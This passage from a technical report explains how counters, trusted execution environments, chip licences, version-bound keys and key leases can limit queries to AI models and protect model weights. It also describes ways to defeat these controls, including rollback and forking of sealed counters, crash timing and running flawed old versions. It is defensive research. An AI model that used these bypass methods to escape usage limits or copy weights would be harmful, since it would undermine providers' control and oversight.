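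OASIS's *Key Management Interoperability Protocol Specification Version 3.0* (2026), a more recent draft, adds separate counters for encryptions, decryptions, signatures and other operations. These record successful uses but don't cap them, though they could still reveal a theft. If ten servers each decrypt a file once and the decryption counter rises by eleven, someone should investigate the extra request.

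Replacing a key can also make its usage count wrong. In 2018, a comment on an OASIS mailing list pointed out that the instructions for replacing a key set the old key's count back to its total. The commenter suspected that the text should have said the new key. A programmer who followed the instructions literally would restore the old key's full allowance every time someone replaced it.

### Counts in HSMs, phones and processors

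Some devices, such as the Thales HSMs mentioned earlier, can also limit decryption. An owner who copies a key into three HSMs for reliability has to check whether they share one count of uses. If each HSM keeps its own count, a limit of 15 allows 45 uses in total.

On most Android phones, the software that handles keys runs in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the phone's ordinary operating system. *Trusted Hart for Mobile RISC-V Security* (Ushakov, Sovio and colleagues, 2022) explains that this protects keys from malicious software elsewhere on the phone. For Android's limited-use keys, the protected hardware in some phones can enforce only a limit of one use. That limit is easier to enforce because the hardware can delete the key after using it. To enforce a limit of ten, it has to store a number that changes after each use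 and that nobody can set back to an earlier value.

Schwarz, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *KeyVisor*, built a processor that keeps the count itself. It works as follows:

1. A program gives the processor a key and a set of rules, such as "decrypt only" or "ten uses".
2. The processor encrypts the key with a secret of its own and returns the result, called a *handle*. The program erases the original key.
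3. To encrypt or decrypt, the program passes the handle and the data to the processor, which checks the rules, recovers the key internally and does the work.
4. The processor lowers the count and cancels the handle when it reaches zero.

The program can store the handle anywhere, because only that processor can open it. The count has to stay inside the processor. If it were part of the handle, an attacker could copy the handle before using it, then switch back to the copy to restore the old count.

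Opening and checking a handle adds 93 clock cycles to each operation. For a typical 1,500-byte internet packet, that makes encryption or decryption about 6% slower than on similar hardware without handles. The added hardware increased the processor's logic by about 16%, mostly because of the AES circuit. Schwarz and colleagues used a small processor and expect the relative increase to be much lower on a larger one.

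A demonstration of the counter used a car whose owner buys a fixed number of uses of a sport mode. The manufacturer sends the car a signing key that works only that many times. For each activation, the motor's controller sends the car's main computer a new random number and switches on the sport mode only if the computer returns the number signed with that key. The car can enforce the limit without an internet connection.

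The counter has 8 bits, so the highest limit is 255 uses, and the processor can track 128 handles at once. The design assumes that attackers use software and do not physically tamper with the chip. This assumption is questionable for a car, because the person with the most to gain from extra uses owns the chip. The prototype keeps its counts in memory that is erased when the power is off, so a real car would need to store them securely overnight.

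### Limiting guesses at a PIN

Phones also count wrong guesses at the PIN that unlocks a key. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values. If a thief could copy the encrypted data to another computer and test 1,000 PINs a second, trying them all would take 17 minutes. If the phone allows only ten tries and the owner chose the PIN at random, the thief's chance is

10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

With a four-digit PIN, it is 1 in 1,000.

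To keep the thief from guessing on another computer, the phone's protected hardware combines the PIN with a secret number unique to that phone. Ushakov and colleagues describe such a number, which the manufacturer typically stores permanently in the chip and which ordinary software cannot read. A typical design then handles each guess in four steps:

1. The chip adds one to its stored count of failed attempts.
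2. It combines the PIN with its secret number and checks the result.
3. If the PIN is right, the chip unlocks the key and sets the count back to zero.
4. If the PIN is wrong, the chip makes the user wait before trying again. At the limit, it refuses further guesses or erases what it needs to unlock the key.

The chip adds one to its count of attempts before checking each guess, so a thief cannot keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power. The waiting times get longer with each failure, which gives the owner time to notice that the phone is missing. Many iPhone owners also set the phone to erase its data after ten failed attempts. Ten tries are usually enough for someone who mistypes, but a child playing with the phone could use them all.

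The 1 in 100,000 figure understates the risk for PINs that people choose themselves. If 2% of owners used one of the ten most popular PINs, a thief who tried those ten would unlock 1 phone in 50. The limit also applies separately to each phone, so even with random PINs, a gang with 1,000 stolen phones has about a 1% chance of opening at least one.

A PIN counter does not limit how often someone who knows the PIN can use the key, because each correct entry resets it. The systems described so far count quite different things:

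| System | What it counts | Can it cap decryptions? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMIP usage limits | Bytes or objects encrypted or signed | No | The key can no longer encrypt or sign |
| Counters in the KMIP 3.0 draft | Each successful operation, by type | No | No limit |
| Thales HSM | Encrypting, decrypting, signing and verifying | Yes | The HSM returns an error |
| Android limited-use key | Uses of the key | Yes | The phone invalidates the key |
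| KeyVisor | Encryptions and decryptions, up to 255 | Yes | The processor cancels the handle |
| Phone PIN | Wrong guesses since the last correct one | No | The phone refuses more guesses or erases data |

### Why counting decryptions does not limit queries

A cap on decryptions works best when each decryption reveals only a little. Suppose a hospital encrypts five million patient records separately and allows each staff member to decrypt 100 a day. Someone who takes over one account can then read at most 100 records a day, or 0.002% of the total.

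Model weights are different, because a computer needs the whole file to run the model. Suppose a company keeps a model's decryption key in an HSM and limits the key to ten uses. A server could use the key once, load the weights into memory and answer ten million queries, and the counter would record one use. An intruder who controlled that server could steal all the weights after that one use.

Decrypting the file in small pieces does not make a usage limit more effective, because any limit high enough to let the server load the model once also lets an intruder copy the whole file. With 1-megabyte chunks, for example, the limit must be at least two million decryptions. Usually, the HSM decrypts only a small second key, which the server uses to decrypt the file. This is faster, but the server can keep the second key and decrypt the file any number of times without the HSM recording it.

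Ordinary operation can also use up a low limit. A company with 200 servers that each restart once a week needs 10,400 decryptions a year. A cap of 11,000 would leave 600 for unexpected restarts, which is hundreds more than a thief would need. The cap can still limit how many machines receive the weights, and an unexplained decryption is a good reason to investigate.

The motor's sport mode is easier to limit than queries to a model because its controller requires a new signature for each activation. A model's owner could write a program that requires a signature before each answer, but someone with the decrypted weights could run them in another program without the check. To limit queries, the owner has to keep the query counter and the decrypted weights in the same protected environment, release the decryption key only to approved software running there, and prevent anyone from restoring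 an earlier count.

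## Keeping a count on a machine the attacker controls

Some customers need to run a model on their own computers, for example because the law forbids sending patients' scans to another company. The provider can put the weights and the query counter in a TEE on the customer's machine.

Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), in *MLCapsule*, built a system of this kind for image classifiers. It uses Intel's SGX, a TEE that runs programs in isolated areas of memory called *enclaves*. Setting it up takes five steps:

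1. The customer downloads the enclave's program, inspects it and starts it.
2. The enclave creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
3. The processor issues an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. It includes the enclave's public key.
4. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them along with a query limit.
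5. The enclave decrypts the weights and *seals* them, which means encrypting them with a key that only the same program on the same processor can recover. The customer stores the sealed file on disk.

If a customer changed the program to ignore the limit, the attestation would describe a different program and the provider would withhold the weights. Copying the sealed file to a second computer would not help, because that computer's processor cannot recover the key.

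After that, the system works offline. For each query, the enclave compares its counter with the limit. If any queries remain, it unseals the weights, runs the model and adds one to the counter, which it saves in the sealed state. Otherwise it returns an error.

On a desktop computer, the VGG-16 network took 1,145 milliseconds to classify an image inside the enclave and 736 outside it, a slowdown of 1.55 times. A smaller network, MobileNet, went from 197 milliseconds outside the enclave to 427 inside, or 2.16 times. Much of the difficulty came from SGX leaving only 90 megabytes of memory for the program. One large layer took about a second until the team decrypted it in 2-megabyte pieces, which cut the time to 97 milliseconds. The team timed the copying, unsealing and computing, but not the saving of the counter.

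Hanzlik and colleagues proved that, if the hardware works as intended, the customer learns no more about the weights than from querying the same model on the provider's server. The customer can still copy the model through its answers, so the query limit matters as much as it does on a server. The proof does not apply if the hardware is compromised, and another team's software attack had recently broken SGX so badly that Hanzlik and colleagues advised against using the processors then on sale.

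MLCapsule can also run without a fixed limit. The customer sends the provider a hash of each query, the provider signs it, and the enclave answers only the query that matches. The provider can count signatures without seeing the queries, but the customer has to be online. A customer who reuses a signature can only repeat the same query, which is harmless with a classifier that always gives the same answer. A language model could give a new answer each time, so the enclave would also have to fix the random numbers the model uses to choose words.

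### Large language models

The enclaves in MLCapsule were far too small for a large language model, but newer TEEs include the graphics processors (GPUs) that run such models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), protection slows most language-model queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and by almost nothing with larger models and longer texts. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of 1 to 3% on the newer B200, but only after careful configuration; with standard software, the loss was 30 to 40%.

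Models can also run in the TEEs of ordinary processors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters this way. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that added attestation to a protected server running Llama 3.1 8B without further slowing the model's answers.

Cloud companies mainly use these TEEs to keep themselves from seeing customers' data. A provider that installs a model on a customer's server relies on the same isolation to keep the customer from seeing the weights.

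This is harder on phones and other small devices, because their TEEs have little secure memory and cannot use the fastest processors. Many recent systems therefore split the model, as *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) explains. The TEE does the light steps between layers, while an ordinary processor does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. Every query still passes through the TEE, which can count it, but an attacker who recovers the original weights can run the model without the TEE.

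*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) presents the use of TEEs to tie licensed weights to one device as new, but MLCapsule's sealed files already did this in 2018. The slowdown is no longer a good reason to reject this approach, at least on data-centre hardware. Preserving the count when the machine is switched off is a harder problem.

### Why an encrypted count can go backwards

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it has to save its count on a disk that the customer controls. Sealing hides the count and reveals any change to the file, but it does not show whether the file is the latest version.

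In a rollback attack, a customer with 1,000 queries copies the sealed file before using any, uses all 1,000, stops the enclave and puts the copy back. The enclave made that file, so it passes every check and the counter returns to zero. Restoring the copy 99 times gives the customer 100,000 queries in total, without breaking any encryption.

The customer can also start two enclaves from the same file and give each different queries. This is called *forking*, and *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes it as another way to defeat the same protection. Both attacks also defeat a detector such as PRADA running inside the enclave, because the detector's record of past queries is in the saved state too.

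*Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, states that after an interruption a protected program should continue from its last saved state, or stop if someone has tampered with that state. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX does not guarantee this by itself. The program needs to keep a record of its latest state where the customer cannot restore an older version.

### Counters in hardware

A *monotonic counter* is a stored number that can be raised but never lowered, even if the power goes off. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and writes the new value into the sealed file. When it restarts, it compares the counter with the value in the file. If the counter reads 57 and the file contains 42, the file is old and the enclave will not run.

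A simple query limit can avoid this comparison by using the hardware counter itself as the count. The sealed file contains only the counter's starting value and the number of queries allowed, neither of which changes. If the counter started at 5,000 and the customer bought 1,000 queries, the enclave stops at 6,000. An old copy of the file has the same two numbers, so an attacker gains nothing by restoring it. Two enclaves started from the same file would share one allowance.

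SGX used to provide monotonic counters, but they were slow and wore out. Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in three days. Removing a battery from the computer's main board deleted all the counters, so an enclave had to stop if its counter was missing rather than start again from zero. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports that Intel has since dropped the feature.

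Many computers have a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a separate security chip with a small permanent memory. Updating its counter takes 97 milliseconds according to Niu and colleagues, and about 25 according to Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) in *CRISP*. Both groups report that it lasts for roughly 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. Hartono and colleagues preferred the protected area of eMMC, a common type of flash storage. The counter there takes 20 milliseconds to update and can reach about 4.3 billion, enough for 13 years at ten queries a second.

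### Raising the counter before answering

Like a phone counting PIN attempts, the enclave has to increase its counter before it releases an answer. Otherwise, the customer could read each answer and then cut the power before the query was counted. If the machine fails after the counter goes up but before the answer appears, an honest customer loses one query.

Raising the counter just before releasing the answer may still be too late. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues) describes a password checker that takes longer when the password is wrong. An attacker could time the check and, if it ran too long, cut the power before the checker recorded the guess. With a language model, the time taken may reveal how long the answer is. It is safest to raise the counter before running the model, though the customer then loses a query if the machine crashes before finishing the answer.

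Losing one query to a crash hardly matters when the limit is 1,000. A provider could add ten spare queries to cover crashes, but it should assume that an attacker will use them too. A crash is much worse when the limit is one. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *One-Time Programs made Practical*, accept that a crash partway through their program can leave an honest user with no result and no second chance.

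An enclave that also saves other information, such as past queries, can fail more seriously. If it crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new file, every file on the disk is older than the counter, and the enclave will never run again. Saving the file first avoids this, but an attacker could then repeatedly stop the enclave between the two steps, collect several different files with the same number, and use them for a forking attack.

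Parno and colleagues solved this by recording the requests themselves instead of counting them. After request rₙ, the protected memory holds

Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data together. The computer saves each request to disk before sending it to the protected program. After a crash, it supplies the previous state and the last request again. The program hashes them and continues only if the result matches the protected memory. It then repeats the same calculation and produces the same answer, so the honest user loses nothing and an attacker learns nothing new.

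This method works only if rerunning the program gives exactly the same output. The program can generate its random numbers from a saved starting point, but GPUs do not always produce identical results from identical calculations. If a small difference changed a word of the output, an attacker could crash the machine on purpose to see a second answer.

### Making the memory last

Parno and colleagues expected a TPM's permanent memory to survive only about 100,000 writes. At ten queries a second, with one write per query, it would last

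100,000 / 10 = 10,000 seconds

or under three hours.

The enclave can make it last longer by reserving a block of queries with each write. It raises the counter once, answers up to 1,000 queries while counting them in its own memory, then raises the counter again. If W is the number of writes the memory can survive, B the block size and q the number of queries per second, then

lifetime = W × B / q

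With blocks of 1,000, the memory lasts 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. But the enclave forgets how many queries it has used when it crashes. It has to treat the whole block as spent, so the customer can lose up to 1,000. The table shows the trade-off at ten queries a second:

| Queries reserved per write | Memory good for 100,000 writes | Memory good for 1.05 million writes | Most queries lost in a crash |
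|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 29 hours | 1 |
| 100 | 12 days | 122 days | 100 |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3.3 years | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 33 years | 10,000 |

Large blocks are better for a busy server. With blocks of 1,000, a server that crashed every week would lose at most 1,000 of its 6 million weekly queries. A doctor who made 50 queries a day on a laptop and switched it off every night would lose 950 a day. With blocks of ten, the doctor would lose at most nine queries a day, and the memory would last about 55 years.

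Hartono and colleagues also combine many updates into one write, but by default their system lets the program continue before the counter goes up. An attacker can then roll back the most recent batch. This may be acceptable for a database that needs speed, but with a query limit it would give the customer answers that are never counted. The system can optionally make a program wait until the counter has caught up. A query limiter could use this option to hold back a group of answers until one write had covered them all. Customers would wait longer for answers but would not lose queries.

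Another version of Memoir writes to the permanent memory only twice each time the computer starts, so 100,000 writes would last over 136 years at one start a day. Between those writes, it keeps its record in a TPM register that loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer needs a backup power supply to give it time to save the record. If the backup fails, the program treats the missing record as tampering and will not continue, and an honest customer could lose far more than 1,000 queries.

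### Asking other machines to remember

Another computer can keep the latest count. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a service that stores a fingerprint of each program's latest files. A program sends a new fingerprint whenever it saves its files, so a restored older copy no longer matches. PALÆMON protects its own records with a hardware counter.

Niu and colleagues object that a central service only moves trust from one company to another. This objection is strong for a customer who distrusts a cloud company, but much weaker here, because the model's provider can run the service and has no reason to falsify the count in the customer's favour. The provider could lend the enclave blocks of queries, just as it would lend credits to its own servers. The customer would have to connect only when a block ran out, but would depend on the provider to keep the service running.

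Matetic and colleagues instead have a group of machines store one another's counters. When an enclave updates its state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from the group. On a local network, an update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds and doesn't wear out any hardware. Between distant regions, it takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

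The size of the group depends on how many machines may fail. If u of the n machines may be unreachable, an enclave can wait for only n − u replies. Any two sets of n − u machines have at least n − 2u in common. If an attacker may also have broken into f machines, the two sets must share at least f + 1, so that an honest machine that saw the last update also answers after the restart. This requires

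n = f + 2u + 1

machines. A group that can tolerate one broken machine and one unreachable one needs four.

Matetic and colleagues say the only way to defeat the group is to reset every machine to its initial state. A customer who has used up an allowance would want to do this, and could try it if they owned every machine. The provider therefore has to count all the customer's machines among the f that an attacker may control. If the customer owns three machines and one machine in the group may be unreachable, the group needs six, with three of them elsewhere. Unless other customers are willing to share their machines, the provider may find it simpler to run a counter service.

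Niu and colleagues found a flaw in ROTE's restart procedure that allowed both rollback and forking. Their own system fixes the flaw and sets up the group using a blockchain instead of a trusted administrator. It uses the blockchain only for setup. With five machines on a local network, it handled about 6,000 updates a second, with delays of 3 to 8 milliseconds.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) applies a similar approach to privacy budgets, which limit how much a system may reveal about the people in its data. A TEE that lost its record of how much of the budget it had used could reveal too much, just as one that lost its query count would answer too many queries. The paper describes designs that can replace machines in the group as preferable to ROTE, which cannot. Any system that runs for years will need to replace machines.

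| Where the latest count is kept | Time per update | Updates before it runs out | What the provider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter, now withdrawn | 80 to 250 ms | 1.05 million | Intel, and flash memory outside the processor |
| TPM | About 25 or 97 ms, depending on the source | 300,000 to 1.4 million | The chip's maker, and that the customer cannot tamper with the chip |
| Protected eMMC storage | 20 ms | 4.3 billion | The storage maker, and whoever first pairs the storage with the enclave |
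| Provider's own server | One trip over the network | No fixed limit | Its own staff and records |
| ROTE group | 1 to 2 ms on a local network | No fixed limit | The administrator, and that nobody can reset the whole group |
| Narrator group | 3 to 8 ms on a local network | No fixed limit | Enough honest machines, and the blockchain used at the start |

Customers also replace their computers, and a hardware counter cannot move to a new one. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system that transfers the old count as an offset and adds it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero. A customer who had used 700 of 1,000 queries would start with an offset of 700 and have 300 left. The old enclave must permanently stop before it transfers the offset, or the customer could use the remaining 300 on both machines.

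### Licensing chips for a fixed amount of work

Some researchers want to put a similar counter in the chips that train and run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Each licence allows a certain amount of computation, measured, for example, in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a licence for 3.9 quadrillion cycles would last about 30 days.

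The licence is a short message that the issuer signs. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and the amount of work allowed. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. It also stores the serial number of the last licence it accepted. It must reject that number and any lower one, or the operator could reuse a licence. A meter on the chip counts the work. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another.

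The case for these licences is strongest for exported chips. A government that allows sales to one country may worry that smugglers will take the chips to another. If thieves stole chips halfway through a 30-day licence, they would get at most 15 days of full-speed work from each. The licences could also help rival countries trust each other to keep an agreement on AI development. Few chips would need them, because high-end AI chips made up less than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2023.

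An operator could try to erase a licensed chip's meter by switching the chip off, just as with a query counter. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the meter's value every hour, and using a small store of electricity to save it again when the power fails. Saving hourly, the chip would take more than 11 years to reach 100,000 writes. But if an operator disabled the electricity store and cut the power just before each save, the chip would never record the work. Counting each hour before it starts would prevent this.

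The most serious objection is again that the owner may tamper with the chip. Physical attacks have extracted secrets from TEEs, and Intel's threat model for SGX, as Hartono and colleagues describe it, excludes attackers who can inspect a running processor. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing TEEs are not designed for unsupervised operators. They discuss sealed enclosures that erase the chip's keys when opened, and a layer of reactive material that would burn the chip. But AI chips are hard to enclose because they produce a lot of heat, and in a cluster of thousands, even rare false alarms could interrupt training.

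Licensing also gives the issuer a lot of power. A government could refuse to renew licences for political reasons, and a thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone. O'Gara and colleagues compare the likely public reaction to the backlash against the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that had a built-in way to listen to private calls and never came into wide use. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each licence. This would make abuse harder, but any party whose approval was essential could stop the chips from working.

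Existing products only partly solve this problem. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain features of a chip. Secure boot, a common feature of personal computers, stops a machine from starting with software that lacks a valid signature. AI chips already count their operations and memory use, but their users can reset those counters. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing AI chips as "nascent". A new chip design can take years to reach production, and any scheme that needs one would leave out the chips already in use.

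## Restricting keys and models to approved versions

A query limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Suppose version 4 of a provider's enclave program has a bug that lets a customer read an answer before the counter goes up. The provider fixes the bug in version 5, but a customer who kept a copy of version 4 can still run it. The processor will correctly attest that it is running version 4. If the provider still accepts that version, it will send the weights, and the customer can make unlimited queries. A monotonic counter does not prevent this, because version 4 can release answers without raising it.

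The provider therefore also has to stop flawed versions from getting the key that decrypts the weights.

### How a key server checks the version

The provider can keep the decryption key on its own server and send it only to machines that pass a check. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* documents a system of this kind for its GPUs. With a minimum version added, the exchange works like this:

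1. The protected program asks for the key, and the key server sends back a fresh nonce.
2. The machine's processor signs a report that contains the nonce, a fingerprint of the program, the version numbers of the program and the firmware beneath it, and a public key whose private half stays in protected memory. A GPU that will run the model attests to its own state as well.
3. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the nonce is the one it sent. It looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs and compares each version number with a minimum.
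4. If everything passes, the server encrypts the weight-decryption key with the public key in the report and sends it. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering queries.

The nonce stops a customer from recording a report made by version 5 and sending it again on behalf of version 4.

The numbers in step 3 are *security version numbers*, which rise only when a release fixes a security flaw. Releases 4.0 to 4.3 might all have the number 6, and release 5.0 the number 7. When the provider raises the minimum to 7, it shuts out every release with the flaw but leaves customers on 5.0 and 5.1 alone. The rule for sending the key is

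program version ≥ program minimum, and firmware version ≥ firmware minimum

Both conditions matter, because even a sound program is not safe if the firmware lets the machine's owner read the program's memory. The AI company Prem explains in its documentation that reports from AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE for whole virtual machines, include firmware and microcode versions for this purpose. Prem also tells users to check that debugging is off. *Confidential Inference Paper*, a document on Anthropic's website, explains that debugging tools would let someone watch or alter the program as it runs.

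NVIDIA's system relies heavily on fingerprints. Operators register approved values for the program and its surroundings, and the server refuses anything that doesn't match. A fingerprint identifies a program exactly, but it doesn't show whether that program is newer or older than another. The provider has to withdraw a flawed release by deleting its fingerprint from the list. A minimum version number is easier to manage when the provider has dozens of old releases to exclude.

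The confidential-computing company OPAQUE wants to standardise this process. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest lets a model's builder sign the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt the weights. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration proves much less because it runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

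An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can sign a report that lists any version, and the signature will pass the server's check. The version check is then useless until someone notices and revokes that chip's certificate. The version check also doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes vulnerable code inside an approved program and a compromised administrator of the key server from the threats its system protects against.

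### Keys that depend on the version

A key server can refuse only the machines that contact it, but in systems such as MLCapsule, the enclave seals the weights to disk and can restart offline. The processor can still restrict older software by making the sealing key depend on the software's version number.

A chain of hashes is one way to do this. The processor starts with a secret for the highest version it will ever support, say 100, and hashes it repeatedly to get a key for each lower version:

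K₉₉ = Hash(K₁₀₀), K₉₈ = Hash(K₉₉), …, K₄ = Hash(K₅)

Version 5 receives only the key K₅. It can hash K₅ to get K₄ and open files that version 4 sealed. Version 4 cannot feasibly get K₅, because it would have to reverse the hash.

Intel's SGX also lets newer versions read older versions' data, but not the reverse. An enclave can specify a security version number when it requests a sealing key, and the processor rejects any number above the enclave's own. The enclave's developer must also choose whether to tie the key to the publisher or to the exact program. If the key depends on the exact program, as in MLCapsule, the publisher's next release can't open the old files, so the provider has to send the weights again.

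On SEV-SNP, a virtual machine can request a key that depends on the firmware version, and the processor rejects requests for versions above the one the platform has committed to. The key that signs attestation reports also depends on the firmware version, so a machine that reverts to older firmware loses the signing key it had under the newer version.

These schemes don't stop an old version of the program from opening files it sealed. Version 5 can seal the weights again under its own key, but a customer who copied version 4's file beforehand can still use it with version 4. Binding keys to versions therefore protects only what the provider delivers after the update. To protect weights already on the customer's disk, the provider must have required the old version to contact the key server at every start, or must be able to keep it from starting.

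*One-way fuses* can stop a machine from running old firmware. They are tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip counts the burned fuses and compares the total with a number in the signed firmware. If three fuses are burned, only firmware numbered 3 or higher will start. Once the owner has installed firmware 4 and burned a fourth fuse, firmware 3 will never start on that machine again. A chip with 16 fuses can raise its minimum version only 16 times.

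| Mechanism | What the new version can do after an update | What the old version can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key server with a minimum version | Get the key | Keep a key it already has, but not get another |
| SGX key tied to the publisher and version | Open its own files and older ones | Open files from its own version or earlier |
| SEV-SNP key tied to the firmware version | Get its own key and older ones | Get keys for its own version or earlier |
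| One-way fuses | Start | Nothing, because it cannot start |

### Keys that expire

Raising the minimum version on a key server affects only later requests. A machine that received the key last week already has it in memory, along with the decrypted weights, and may run for months before it restarts and has to request the key again. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a draft written for the IETF, makes a similar point about confidential computing in general: systems check the environment when a session or workload starts, rather than each time sensitive information leaves it.

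A *key lease* forces the machine to come back. The server sends the key with an expiry time, and the program must erase the key and the weights at that time unless it has attested again. Suppose a machine renews a 24-hour lease at 9 a.m. An hour later someone finds a serious flaw, and the provider raises the minimum immediately. The machine can still run the flawed version until 9 a.m. the next day, so the exposure lasts

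24 − 1 = 23 hours

unless someone can cut the session sooner.

A shorter lease reduces the exposure but makes customers more dependent on the key server. The table assumes 1,000 machines that renew only when their leases expire, at evenly spread times:

| Lease | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Renewals per day | Machines stopped by a two-hour server failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24,000 | All |
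| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 1,000 | 83 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 143 | 12 |

Machines can renew their leases early in case renewal fails. If they renewed 24-hour leases every 12 hours, a two-hour failure wouldn't stop any of them, and the longest exposure would still be 24 hours.

The provider's ability to end a session early depends on who runs the machine. NVIDIA notes that the platform's operator can delete the running program, even though it can't see the weights. A cloud company would probably do this if the provider asked, but a customer exploiting the flaw on their own server would not, and could also block any message telling the program to stop. The program could instead require a fresh signature from the provider every five minutes, which is equivalent to a five-minute lease.

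Leases also rely on the software they are meant to restrict. The program has to erase the key on time, and it needs a clock the customer cannot set back. If the flaw lets an attacker read the weights, even a short exposure may be too long. At 1 gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte file takes 4.4 hours to copy, so a one-hour lease might interrupt the theft, while 23 hours would leave time for five copies. After a theft, refusing to renew the lease does not protect the stolen weights, and changing the key protects only models the provider encrypts later.

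Das proposes checking permission before each release of sensitive information, such as token scores or a model's internal values. The check would include the current security period, so a policy change could take effect mid-session. But the draft does not cover ordinary answers, and Das warns that software alone cannot rule out other ways for information to escape. If the flawed program performed the check, an attacker might be able to skip it just as they skipped the query counter.

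### Retiring hosted models

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can end all use of an old version by shutting it down. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. All requests to a retired model fail. The company's stated reason for retiring models is to make room for new ones, not security.

If a known weakness in an old model stayed open for sixty days, an attacker sending 1,000 requests per minute could make 86 million queries, more than twice as many as the last-layer attack on babbage needed. The provider could instead remove the risky feature at once and keep the rest of the model running until customers have moved off it, much as OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after that attack.

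The provider also has to close every route to the old version. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 from its own API on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gave 23 August as the shutdown date for the same model, so existing Google customers were due to have it for another four months. According to Anthropic's documentation, Google and Amazon set their own schedules on the platforms they operate. This delay is harmless when the aim is to free up capacity, but if the aim were to remove a weakness, an attacker with an account at the slower company could still exploit it.

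Providers can also redirect requests to a newer model. When a model's developer gives too little notice before retiring it, the data company Databricks sometimes sends customers' requests to a similar version for the rest of the usual notice period. It does this only if the replacement costs the same and works with existing programs. Redirecting closes the old version immediately without breaking customers' software, although the answers may change.

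### Reasoning that older models may not read

Switching models mid-conversation can carry one model's encrypted reasoning to another. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic announced defences against distillation on 12 October 2026, including a rule that older models may not read protected reasoning from newer ones. The rule is meant to keep people from moving an advanced model's reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards.

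Anthropic had already applied the rule to Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Each block of reasoning records which model wrote it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 can read blocks from earlier models, but they can't read its blocks. If a customer sends a block to a model that may not read it, the API removes the block and doesn't charge for it. The model still receives the visible conversation but answers without the removed reasoning.

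New versions can therefore read what old ones wrote but not the reverse, as with SGX's sealing keys. However, Anthropic's rule does not depend only on age. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists which models could read each other's reasoning in November 2026. These are four of them, on Anthropic's own API:

| Reasoning written by | Fable 5.2 can read it | Fable 5.1 can | Opus 5.5 can | Sonnet 5.5 can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
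| Fable 5.2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, even though Opus 5.5 came out later. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the restriction in terms of capability rather than age.

### The cost of shutting out old versions

Honest customers also depend on old versions. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, automated tasks on the platform Make stopped working if their owners had not chosen a new model, as Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* had warned. The rule on reasoning causes problems that are harder to detect. If a company's software switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 partway through a task, it loses Fable's reasoning. By default the API does not report the loss, so the developers may notice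 only that the work has got worse.

Updates can cause lockouts on customers' machines. The confidential-computing company enclaive lists outdated GPU firmware as a cause of failed attestation, but updating it can also cause a failure if the key server does not yet recognise the new version. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to update the approved values before the server releases production keys. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the server should refuse a virtual machine even for starting with a different number of processors from the approved build.

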